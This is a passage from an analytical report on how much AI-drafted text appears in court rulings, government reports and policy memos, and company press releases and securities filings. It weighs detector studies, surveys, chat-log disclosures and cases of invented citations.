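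Judges have reasons to keep quiet about their own use of AI too. In February 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled on a challenge to a Texas election law. The panel remarked that the district judge, Xavier Rodriguez, had told *The Wall Street Journal* how AI helped him with an election case, though the panel wasn't certain it was the same case. It also quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), a law blog post. Rodriguez is a co-author of the Northwestern survey, which was confidential and closed two months before the ruling, so the remark can't have affected the answers. However, a Senate inquiry into two other judges had been in the news only weeks before the survey began.

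### Errors that came to light

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion that misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained invented quotations. Three weeks later Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi blocked a state law with an order that referred to parties and declarations that didn't exist. Litigants pointed out the errors, and both judges withdrew the documents. They explained the cause only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley questioned them, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. A law school intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT for research, and a clerk of Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather information from the case file. Both judges said the documents were early drafts that their chambers had published by mistake before the usual review.

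Neals wrote that his intern had broken chambers policy without telling anyone. If he had received the Northwestern survey that June, he could honestly have answered that no one in his chambers used AI.

After his temporary order against Mississippi's law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges, Wingate issued a longer-lasting injunction. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that on 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the district court to give the case to another judge. The appeals court found that the temporary order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, attributed to the law four phrases that aren't in it, and cited declarations by four people who "may not even exist". Wingate's corrected version of that order still cited a nonexistent case.

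It isn't clear that AI changed Wingate's decision. He blocked the law in the first order, in the corrected version and again in the injunction, so removing most of the invented material didn't change the result. The first draft may have led him to a conclusion he then kept, but there is no way to know what he would have decided without it. The errors had a clearer effect on what happened afterwards, because the Fifth Circuit relied on them when it took the case from him. They may not have been decisive for the injunction itself, since the court also thought he had misread Supreme Court precedents.

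This kind of evidence can also disappear. Wingate's court took the first order off the docket, the public record of the case, and refused to restore it when the state asked. The Fifth Circuit called itself "lucky" that the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. A researcher who ran a detector on the orders left on the docket could have missed the one that caused the problem.

We can't estimate from two withdrawn orders how often judges or their staff draft with AI. The office that administers the federal courts told Grassley that it knew of incidents anecdotally but didn't track them nationally, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Most AI use would never become an incident, because if a clerk checks every citation, the losing side has no citation errors to complain about.

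### Detectors and judicial opinions

A detector can find AI text even when nobody admits to using AI and the text contains no mistakes. Researchers have applied detectors much less to opinions than to complaints. Atkinson and O'Bryan mention an informal 2026 analysis by Denain of federal opinions from CourtListener, a free archive. No estimate for opinions seems to correct for a detector's errors as carefully as the Stanford study of state complaints did.

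Judicial opinions are also hard to test for AI drafting because judges quote statutes, contracts and the parties' arguments at length. If a judge copies a paragraph from a lawyer's AI-written brief, a detector may correctly flag it even though the judge has never used a chatbot. A careful study would remove quotations and compare the flagged passages with the briefs in the same case. Detectors are also hard to check on opinions, because researchers know of very few that were drafted with AI.

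The most common uses of AI in the Northwestern survey, legal research and document review, do not necessarily leave AI text in the opinion. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that Rodriguez might start on a request to decide an age discrimination case before trial by uploading all the evidence and asking the tool to find statements that appear discriminatory. If the tool missed one in a deposition and Rodriguez didn't find it himself, the omission could affect his ruling, and AI-text detectors wouldn't reveal it. He and two other judges also said they use AI to help draft rulings and orders, but not to decide how to rule.

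In May 2026, *A federal court opinion that was about half AI-composed* (Golub, 2026) publicised online a detector score for one opinion by a magistrate judge in eastern Oklahoma. As with other detector scores, "half" could describe how much of the text an LLM touched or how heavily it edited, and neither would show who did the reasoning. Some of the AI text could also have come from one side's brief.

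We would also need to know how people came to notice the opinion. If someone ran every new federal opinion through a detector and posted the most striking result, even a false positive rate of 0.02% would produce about one false flag per 5,000 human-written opinions, and people would hear about that one. A high score on a long opinion is still some evidence of AI drafting, but a version history or an explanation from the judge would be much better evidence of how it was written.

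### More lawsuits without lawyers

The evidence is stronger for what people send to courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since the 2005 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. People represented themselves in roughly 11% of cases for about two decades, then in 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. If the number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed the same, the number of self-represented cases rose by about 63%.

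*Pro Se Automation*, which sampled 1,600 complaints, appears to be another version of this study. The share of complaints the detector flagged rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. If the sample has 200 complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026, the 18% represents 36 complaints and has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The complaints came from RECAP, an archive that depends largely on users sharing documents they have bought from the courts, so it may underrepresent cases that interest only the parties.

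The main reason to think LLMs caused the rise in self-representation is its timing. The share had stayed near 11% through the Great Recession and several waves of litigation, then rose after capable LLMs became available. The types of case involved also support this explanation. The increase came mostly in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task is to give a well-organised account of what happened. It was almost absent in patent and securities fraud cases, which require expertise that takes a long time to acquire.

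However, everyone gained access to LLMs at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without them, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have measured a causal effect. The flagged complaints don't show how many lawsuits LLMs caused either. Someone who would have sued anyway may use AI to write the complaint, and someone who sues because a chatbot encouraged them may fill in the court's form by hand.

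If LLMs did bring in more cases, they have changed how judges spend their time, whether or not they have changed the rulings. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in the first 180 days of self-represented cases. By the second quarter of 2025, the total per court was 158% above its average before LLMs, because there were more cases and more activity in each. The cases weren't ending faster, and their outcomes suggested little change in the quality of the claims.

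Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil litigation. Suing in federal court costs $405, about twice the typical state fee, and federal judges hold complaints to a stricter standard. KQED reported high shares for two California counties from the Stanford study, which is consistent with Shah and Levy's expectation.

### Orders that lawyers draft for judges

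AI text can also enter a ruling through a proposed order. In many American courts, a judge asks one side's lawyer to write the order, or lawyers attach a draft to their motion. The judge may edit the draft, and it becomes a ruling when the judge signs it. The practice saves judges time and is much older than LLMs. An LLM can therefore write a court's ruling even if nobody at the court uses one.

This seems to have happened in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia. The wife asked the trial court to reopen the case, and the court refused in an order that relied on two decisions that don't exist. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order in June 2025. It observed that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order, but made no finding about how the invented decisions got there. The lawyer's brief on appeal cited more invented decisions. The appeals court fined the lawyer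 $2,500 and wrote that irregularities in the filings suggested the use of generative AI.

In a survey, the trial judge could have truthfully reported never using AI, while a detector might have counted the order as AI-assisted writing by a judge. The invented decisions exposed the problem, but the order would still stand if the wife had accepted the refusal.

How much the AI text influenced the refusal depends on when the judge decided. If the judge ruled at a hearing and signed a draft later, the invented precedents in the draft did not influence the ruling. If the judge read the proposed order first, they may be part of the reason for it. Researchers could study this by comparing signed orders with the proposed versions, where both are on file, and with the hearing transcripts.

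### Counting invented citations

The most frequently cited figures on AI in courts come from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. He keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about filings that contained false AI-generated material, typically invented citations. It held 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By early April 2026 it held over 1,200, about 800 of them from American courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). At that pace of four or five new cases a day, the total would have passed 2,000 by the end of October. A separate count in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, which covers only American federal courts, lists 367 cases for 2025 and more than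 220 for the first three months of 2026.

We can't infer the rate of AI use from these counts. A filing reaches the database only if the author used an LLM, the LLM made something up, the author failed to check it, the judge or the other side noticed, and the judge wrote about it. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs in a year and 10% of the drafts contain an invented case. If lawyers fix four-fifths of those drafts before filing and judges write about half of the rest, the database gains 100 entries. If lawyers file 40,000 AI-drafted briefs the next year, but better models have cut the share of drafts with invented cases to 2.5%, the database again gains 100 entries, although AI use has quadrupled. More vigilant judges could also raise the count without any change in how lawyers work.

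A rough comparison suggests that most AI-assisted filings never reach a database like Charlotin's. Federal courts received a little over 200,000 civil cases a year in Shah and Levy's data. If the pace of early 2026 continued all year, there would be about 880 federal cases with false AI material, or roughly four for every thousand new lawsuits. The detector flagged 180 of every thousand complaints. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because invented citations turn up more in briefs than in complaints.

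The counts are more useful as a measure of the trouble that unchecked AI text causes. Bloomberg Government describes a New York case in which magistrate judge Lee Dunst found that five decisions cited in a motion didn't exist. Dunst wrote that he had to survey the law on attorney misconduct instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". Penalties have also risen. Dunst's survey found that they tended to be between $1,500 and $5,000, while OPB reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in March 2026.

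Fake cases can also spread through the databases that lawyers and judges use for research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a court opinion that reproduced the text of a fake case. Two legal databases included the text, and the citations within it led to further fake cases. The databases later added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image, so readers could examine the fake case without following its citations.

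### Courts outside the United States

Elsewhere, most of the evidence comes from errors that somebody noticed. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a decision, which cited invented cases. Lee (2026) notes in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that the province's judges have no approved AI tool, so the judge must have used a commercial product. An official usage log would therefore not have recorded this use. Quebec's courts have since adopted guidelines that forbid judges from drafting their reasons with AI.

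Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports that Brazil's courts have an estimated backlog of 80 million cases and increasingly use AI to process claims. The backlog helps explain why courts want the tools, but processing can mean anything from sorting files to drafting rulings, so this doesn't show how much of their writing is done with AI.

In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises the results, which the Bureau shared with *The Guardian*. As with Charlotin's database, the count includes only cases in which a judge noticed the problem and wrote about it. In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an AI-invented ruling attributed to a senior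 judge.

Another case involved evidence instead of legal argument. A police officer investigating a serious assault gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it to write a victim personal statement, which describes to the court how a crime has affected someone. The officer asked for the highest sentence and for a statement "to make a judge or reader weep". Checking citations would not have exposed this, because the statement was meant to describe real suffering in more moving words. The Court of Appeal said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. It refused to let the offender challenge the four-year sentence, but we can't tell from this whether a plainer statement would have led to a shorter sentence.

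## How much AI drafting is there in government reports and policy memos?

Some government publications contain a noticeable amount of AI text, but formal policy documents seem to contain very little. In a study of American and Chinese sources, a detector flagged between 0% and 14% of the text from early 2026, depending on the source. Policy memos are much harder to measure because governments rarely publish them, so most evidence about them comes from chat records and occasional mistakes.

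### A pilot study of ten sources

For their July 2026 pilot study, Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 documents from ten sources, with up to 100 per source for each of 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026 (before 25 April). They measured the fraction of each document that Pangram flagged, then averaged those fractions for each source. A result of 10% could therefore mean that an LLM wrote one document in ten, or a tenth of every document.

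| Source | Type of document | Documents, 2026 | Text flagged, 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper | Commentary | 100 | 14% | 9–21% |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules, news and commentary | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| Chinese science ministry | Reports on its work | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | Essays | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
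| DARPA, the US defence research agency | News | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
| US Federal Register | Rules and notices that mention AI | 86 | 1% | 0–3% |
| China's State Council | Formal policy documents that mention AI | 19 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Chinese government website | Official commentary on policies that mention AI | 100 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Other Chinese ministries | Ministry documents that mention AI | 65 | 0% | 0–1% |
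| White House science office | News | 5 | 0% | 0% |

In the 2021 documents, which serve as the control, Pangram flagged about 1% of the Cyberspace Administration's text and almost none of the text from the other nine sources, so false positives are unlikely to explain the high figures for 2026. Only the top four results are statistically distinguishable from zero. DARPA's 8% comes from 13 articles, and one article about a competition to trace biological threats accounts for five of the eight percentage points.

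Atkinson and O'Bryan conclude that American AI text is concentrated downstream of policy, in essays and publicity, while Chinese AI text appears closer to policymaking. The Cyberspace Administration, for instance, writes many of China's rules on generative AI. But its sample mixes rules with news and commentary, and the study's high-scoring example from it is an essay praising a new policy on digital services for foreign visitors. The science ministry's high-scoring examples report on a newspaper's anniversary and a meeting with officials from Montenegro. Formal documents from the State Council, China's cabinet, and from other ministries scored 1% or less, as did the Federal Register. This suggests that in both countries AI writes text about policy more often than policy itself, although the low score for official commentary doesn't fit that pattern. Pangram may also miss more AI text in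 formal documents.

A flagged text doesn't always show that the institution publishing it used AI, because the text may have been written elsewhere. One *PLA Daily* commentary that Pangram scored as entirely AI-written came from Xinhua, the state news agency, and many of the authors in *Military Review* are defence researchers.

Besides the usual weaknesses of detectors, the study has other limits, several of which Atkinson and O'Bryan point out. Pangram helped fund the work, and there is little independent evidence of how well its detector works in Chinese. The flagged shares are not corrected for AI text that Pangram missed. Four of the sources include only documents that mention AI, so a rule about train brakes would probably not be in the sample. The researchers also cut documents off at 50,000 characters, which shortened 123 of the 386 Federal Register documents. Long American rules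 usually begin with an explanation and end with the legally binding text, so the cut may have removed the binding text, which matters most.

Atkinson and O'Bryan think government AI use is worth tracking partly because it may affect how officials regulate AI. They cite an experiment in which exposure to LLMs changed civilians' policy preferences. Scanning government documents for AI-written text could also reveal uses that agencies leave out of their official lists. If detectors become able to identify particular models, scans could show whether American export controls limit which models the Chinese government uses. They propose scanning a fixed set of sources every month and treating a rise in detected AI text as a reason to investigate, not as proof. They also warn that publishing the results could lead to false accusations, or encourage governments to adopt AI faster because a rival seems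 ahead.

### Requests for chat records

A government might publish its new bus policy, but it would normally keep the memo setting out the options inside the ministry, along with briefings and cabinet papers. The published text is a poor guide to AI use in these internal documents, since officials may have used an LLM only for the press release, or only for the memo.

In March 2025 *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain records of how Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, used ChatGPT. According to *The Independent*, he had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. The question about small businesses comes closest to policy advice. The records show what Kyle asked and what ChatGPT answered, but not whether the answer changed anything he did. In *Tips on prompting ChatGPT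 for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, Willison (2025) regretted that the magazine had published highlights without the raw data.

The wording of the request mattered. Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), refused to release his full ChatGPT history in February 2025, as DSIT's *FOI2025-00038* (2025) records. *New Scientist*'s reporter was also turned down at first and succeeded by asking only for queries made "in an official capacity", according to London Freelance Branch's *What’s been advising government on ‘AI’ policy?*

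Similar requests soon failed. Later in March 2025 somebody asked for the official chatbot exchanges of four other ministers in the department. In April DSIT confirmed in its *Response* (2025) that it held such records, which implies that at least one of the four had used a chatbot for work. It refused to release them because separating out the exempt material would be a "grossly oppressive burden". The department also refused a request for its staff's records, in DSIT's *FOI2025-00257* (2025), and one covering ministers across government, in DSIT's *FOI2025-00262* (2025). The Scottish Government told a requester that it had no records because its ministers don't use LLMs for government business, but that answer relies on the ministers' own word.

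The legal principle seems fairly secure in Britain, despite these refusals. The ICO, the British regulator, tells public authorities in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that the law covers both AI output and the prompts behind it. Officials must search a chatbot's stored conversations when a request covers them. The exemption for burdensome requests still applies, so a request about one policy and one month probably has a better chance than a request for everything.

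Reporters in Washington state requested two years of records from nearly a dozen cities, obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs and found widespread use in Bellingham and Everett, according to Cascade PBS. Officials had asked ChatGPT for policy documents, mayoral letters and replies to residents.

One of these logs allows a direct comparison between a draft and the final document. An assistant to Kim Lund, the mayor of Bellingham, gave ChatGPT a state agency's call for grant proposals and asked it to write a letter supporting the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe, and to include some facts about violence in native communities. About half of the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). A detector might have produced a similar percentage, but only the log shows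 that the assistant left the choice of facts to ChatGPT. The tribe didn't get the grant.

Logs can also show an official steering the tool towards a decision. Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* describes an investigation in Bellingham into an employee who allegedly used ChatGPT to favour a particular vendor for a city contract. If the allegation is true, the employee had already chosen the vendor and used ChatGPT to help carry out that choice.

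### Inventories, usage figures and surveys

The American government's inventory of AI uses listed over 2,000 entries for 2024 and over 3,000 for 2025, according to figures that Atkinson and O'Bryan cite. The increase isn't a reliable measure of growth in AI drafting, because an entry might describe a chatbot that thousands of officials use every day or a program that counts fish, and agencies may have become better at reporting. Inventories are more useful for deciding which offices to ask about, particularly where AI sorts or summarises documents but none of its text appears in the final version.

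Usage figures from a government's own assistant measure activity more directly. Redbox, the British government's former chatbot, received about five messages per user per week, but that average doesn't show whether officials were drafting memos or asking about spreadsheet formulas. An evaluation of such an assistant could compare a sample of its replies with the documents that officials later sent, as the reporters did with Lund's letter. Users' estimates of time saved are a weaker measure for this purpose because an official can save an hour without changing any of the advice.

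Staff surveys can cover AI use on personal phones and private accounts, which inventories and official logs leave out. But like the survey of federal judges, they depend on full and honest answers. Asking officials whether an LLM suggested any of the options in the last memo they sent would tell us more than asking whether they use AI at work.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

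In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that Australia uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet the conditions for their benefits. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the company agreed to a partial refund after a researcher noticed references to work that doesn't exist.

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. With the consent of its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), it had used a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the computer code behind the system. Shortly before delivering the report, it also used ChatGPT and its own AI platform, without DEWR's consent, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Correspondence that DEWR released shows that it asked for A$97,587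 back.

Deloitte's report cited two nonexistent books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles, which supports Deloitte's explanation that the software garbled real sources while formatting them. If that is what happened, the invented books did not influence the recommendations, because the team had finished its analysis before the sources were formatted.

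One error may have gone beyond formatting. The report gave a false title for a law article by Terry Carney and cited it to justify a modular design for the software. According to a journalist's enquiry in the DEWR files, the real article argues against excessive conditions on welfare, so correcting the title wouldn't make it support the advice. But modular design is standard practice in software, and Deloitte would probably have recommended it without the article.

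Deloitte told DEWR that the corrections changed none of the findings or recommendations. DEWR had warned that the errors risked undermining the "substance and credibility" of both. There are reasons for some caution about Deloitte's assurances. In its first letter, Deloitte said staff had reviewed the AI output but missed some errors, but in an October apology Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the report needed further corrections in February 2026.

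The AI code analysis had more potential to affect the findings than the citations did, since one purpose of the review was to check whether the system's code matched the law. The scandal was about the citations, and Deloitte mentioned the code analysis in its methods only in the corrected version. Neither a detector nor a search for fake references would have found the code analysis.

### The MAHA report

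In May 2025 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., issued the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on childhood disease. Undark's *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) found seven cited sources that didn't appear to exist. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) counted four nonexistent papers and three real ones that the MAHA report misdescribed.

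Unlike Deloitte, the White House did not acknowledge using AI and blamed "formatting issues". Some web addresses in the MAHA report's footnotes contained "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT can leave in its output, according to Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. An expert quoted in Law360's *MAHA Report's Fake Citations A Red Flag For Experts* thought it impossible to know for certain whether AI was involved. The marker makes it very likely that ChatGPT supplied or handled some of the references, but it doesn't show who wrote the rest of the report.

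The corrected version shows which claims depended on the fake papers. Tuquero found that the figures for anxiety and depression among adolescents barely changed when a real source replaced the invented one. The new version drops the claim that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25–40% of mild asthma cases and refers only to "evidence of overprescription". A specific claim about antidepressant advertising aimed at teenagers became vaguer, and is now supported by a study of data from 1994 to 2001.

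The errors affected the evidence, but in each case the general argument still held. We would expect this if the writers already knew what they wanted to argue and then asked a chatbot for references, a request that often led chatbots of the time to invent sources. The report was an assessment meant to provide a scientific basis for later policy, so a researcher looking for an effect on decisions could check whether later policy documents repeat the 25–40% figure.

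### Regulations written with Gemini

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write a first version. "We want good enough," he told a meeting. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work of writing a rule. The sample document it produced seemed to lack the text that would enter the federal code.

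One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not published it. Two senior technology officials in the Trump administration doubted Zerzan's claim that his department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "a marketing thing". It is therefore unclear how many rules the department will draft with Gemini.

American law requires agencies to reach their rules through reasoned decision-making. When somebody challenges a rule, courts look at the preamble, the part of the regulation that explains the agency's reasons. The presenter described much of the preamble as "word salad". Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. If an LLM writes the reasons after officials have chosen the rule, the preamble may not describe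 why they chose it. Lawyers can also write reasons after the fact, but an LLM makes it much quicker.

Preambles are probably the best place to look for AI text, since they are long and less formulaic than the rules. A researcher could run a detector on the department's preambles from before 2022 and compare them with new ones. If staff only proofread what Gemini writes, the difference should be large. A small difference would be hard to interpret, because staff might have rewritten the drafts, stopped using the tool or used a model whose text the detector misses. Prompt logs would resolve this uncertainty, but American agencies can often withhold internal drafts and deliberations.

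AI can also affect a regulation without writing any of it. Agencies have to consider public comments on a proposed rule. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments by topic and sentiment. If a tool labels a serious objection as neutral and no official reads it, the agency may keep a provision it would otherwise have changed, and an AI-text detector would find no sign of this in the published rule.

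## How far has AI drafting entered company statements and strategy?

Companies now write much of their publicity with AI. By June 2026, almost half of the press releases on the largest American distribution service contained some AI text. Researchers have found far less of it in the reports that securities law requires. Strategy is harder to study because companies usually announce their decisions without explaining how they made them.

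### Press releases

Weixin Liang's team at Stanford published the first large count in 2025. The team applied its mixture method, which estimates the AI-written share of text from word frequencies, to 537,413 company press releases, 15,919 United Nations press releases, 687,241 complaints from customers of financial firms and 304.3 million job advertisements, all from up to September 2024. At the peak, LLMs wrote about 24% of the text in company press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases, roughly 18% in the complaints and just under 10% in job advertisements from small firms.

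Across the four kinds of text, the estimated share written with AI rose from 1.5% to 15% in the nine months after ChatGPT's release, according to Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*. It then seemed to level off in 2024. Perhaps most people who wanted to use the tools were already using them. Newer models may also have produced fewer of the telltale words, in which case use could have kept growing without raising the estimate.

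Later figures suggest the pause did not last. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports that 48% of releases on PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI text, roughly double the rate a year earlier. Aerts wrote the article for Pangram, which sells the detector used for the count and benefits when AI text looks common.

The 24% from Liang's team is an estimated share of text, while Pangram's 48% is the share of releases containing any AI text, so the two figures don't show that AI use has doubled since 2024. If LLMs wrote half of each flagged release and all releases were equally long, 48% of releases would amount to 24% of the text, and AI use would not have grown. The 24% was also the highest level in Liang's data, and the level on PR Newswire was lower. Pangram's comparison between June 2025 and June 2026 is better evidence of growth because it uses the same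 unit and distributor, provided that the same version of the detector scored both years. The headline is also misleading, since a release that "contains" AI text may be mostly human-written.

Even so, AI drafting is much more common in press releases than in most public writing. Pew Research Center found signs of AI in one in ten of the webpages it sampled in July 2026.

Journalists have also searched company documents for a single phrase, as they did with "I rise to speak" in Parliament. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) reports that *Barron's* found sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" in 49 documents from large American companies in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. Two of the companies, Citizens Financial Group and Synopsys, told *Barron's* that their communications teams use AI. Charles Schwab said that a person had written its sentence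 unaided. The phrase was a cliché before chatbots existed, so the fourfold rise is a hint that AI use has grown, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

### Earnings calls

Executives of most large listed companies hold a conference call with investors every quarter. They read out prepared remarks, then take questions from analysts. This is convenient for researchers because the same people talk about the same results on the same day, first from a script and then without one.

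Irons's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, used two commercial detectors to compare prepared remarks with managers' answers before and after the release of GPT-4 in early 2023. AI-like text increased significantly in the remarks but not in the answers. Suppose a detector flagged 2% of remarks and 1% of answers before the release, and 9% and 1.5% afterwards. The flagged share would have risen by 7 percentage points for remarks and 0.5 for answers, so 6.5 points of the rise would be specific to the remarks. If executives had merely picked up AI's vocabulary from their reading, we would expect their answers to change too.

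AI may influence executives' answers to analysts. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has a system that predicts what analysts will ask and assesses the tone and delivery of its executives' replies, according to Controllers Council's *AI Is Co-Writing Financial Reports. Here’s Why That Matters*, which reposts a *Wall Street Journal* story. If an executive has rehearsed with the system, part of the substance of their answer may have come from an LLM.

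Irons found AI-like text more often at smaller and younger companies, which presumably have fewer people to write scripts. *More Than Human*, a study of calls from 2015 to 2024, describes AI-generated language as widespread and increasingly common across industries. The years before ChatGPT serve mainly as a control.

### Securities filings

American public companies must also file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. In March 2026 Denain, whose informal analysis of court opinions was discussed earlier, did the same for company documents. According to Atkinson and O'Bryan's summary, the analysis found AI text in the prepared remarks of earnings calls but little sign of it in SEC filings. The summary gives no rates, so it supports only the conclusion that AI text was more common in the prepared remarks than in the filings.

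An earlier estimate for filings is also low. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites research that attributed up to 4.5% of new text in company disclosures in 2024 to generative AI. That research found statistically significant AI use in all five types of text it covered: earnings press releases, prepared remarks, the annual report sections on risks and on management's view of the results, and the filings companies make before selling shares to the public. Liang's estimate for press releases in general that year was 24%, which suggests that companies were more cautious with financial news than with product launches, although the two teams used different methods.

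*When AI writes risk*, from the Spanish business school Esade, describes a study of more than five million sentences from the risk sections of American companies' reports between 2019 and 2024. AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT's release. That rise could still leave "little" AI text in filings, because its size depends on the share of sentences flagged before the release, which must have been almost entirely false positives. If the software flagged 2% of sentences before the release, a 38% rise takes the figure to 2.8%, and less than one sentence in a hundred is newly AI-written. If it flagged 10%, the figure rises to 13.8%, and about 4% of sentences are newly AI-written.

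### Why filings might differ

Legal review is the obvious explanation, since enough edits will remove an LLM's style. False or misleading statements in a filing can lead to civil and criminal liability, so lawyers, auditors and finance staff check the text line by line. If an LLM writes that a company enjoyed "strong momentum across the business", a lawyer may insist on "revenue rose in two of our three divisions".

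This can't be the whole explanation, because lawyers commonly read earnings call scripts too, and the law against misleading investors also covers what executives say aloud. The legal stakes are somewhat higher for quarterly and annual reports, which the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify.

Copying probably also keeps the AI-written share of annual reports low. Much of a report repeats the previous year's wording, because the lawyers have already approved it and any change can lead readers to ask what has happened to the company. If a company rewrites a tenth of its risk section and an LLM produces half of the new sentences, only 5% of the section is AI-written. This is a good reason to measure the AI-written share of new text, as the 4.5% estimate does, rather than of the whole document.

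Detectors might also miss AI text in formal prose, as they do in some scientific writing. The detector behind the 4.5% figure picked up even very small amounts of AI text when tested on realistic disclosures. That result is reassuring for the models of 2024, but it may not hold for newer ones. Nobody has properly separated these explanations. One could compare the new sentences in a company's filing with its press release and call script for the same quarter, which would hold the company and the news constant. To isolate the lawyers' effect, a researcher would need drafts from before and after legal review.

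Some companies say they use AI for filings. In late 2025 Thad Trent, the finance chief of the chipmaker ON Semiconductor, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company used to ask AI for a paragraph of its management discussion and was getting to the point of "Write the whole section for me". The manager in charge of regulatory reporting was editing the output less and less. Hewlett Packard Enterprise planned to use its own model to write a first draft of its financial statements, possibly for the quarter ending in January 2026. If other companies follow and their staff also edit less, AI text should become easier to find in filings.

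In a show of hands at an industry event in April 2025, 28% of those present said they used generative AI to help prepare external reports, another 16% said they used it extensively and 57% said they did not use it. These figures are only a rough guide, and people who attend such events may be keener on new tools than their colleagues. Companies have no specific duty to disclose whether AI helped to write a financial report, so outsiders can't check the answers against a public record.

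### Do investors respond differently?

Studies disagree about how investors respond to AI text in company statements. Esade reports that risk sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but more standardised and less specific to the company. Trading volumes were lower and prices reacted less in the minutes after their release. Irons found that AI-like text in company disclosures was more positive, and that share prices followed its tone less closely than that of the other text. By contrast, *More Than Human* associates AI-generated language in earnings calls with larger market responses and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts.

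Differences between the documents may explain some of this. A risk section is useful when it describes dangers specific to the company, and smoothing the prose can remove that detail. A call script needs to be easy to follow, and *More Than Human* found greater benefits at companies whose chief executives normally speak unclearly. The kind of company that uses AI also matters. If small companies use it more and fewer analysts follow them, their share prices may react weakly for reasons unrelated to the prose.

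*More Than Human* tries to address this using instrumental variables, a technique that relies on an outside factor that changes how much AI a company uses and affects investors' reactions only through that use. The study concludes that the benefits are probably causal, but this depends on the assumption about the outside factor, which data alone can't prove. The results also concern what investors do after reading a statement, so they are not evidence that AI changed what the company decided to announce.

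### Strategy

AI wording in a press release is not evidence of who chose the strategy it announces. The board may have made that choice a year before the communications department used a chatbot to draft the announcement.

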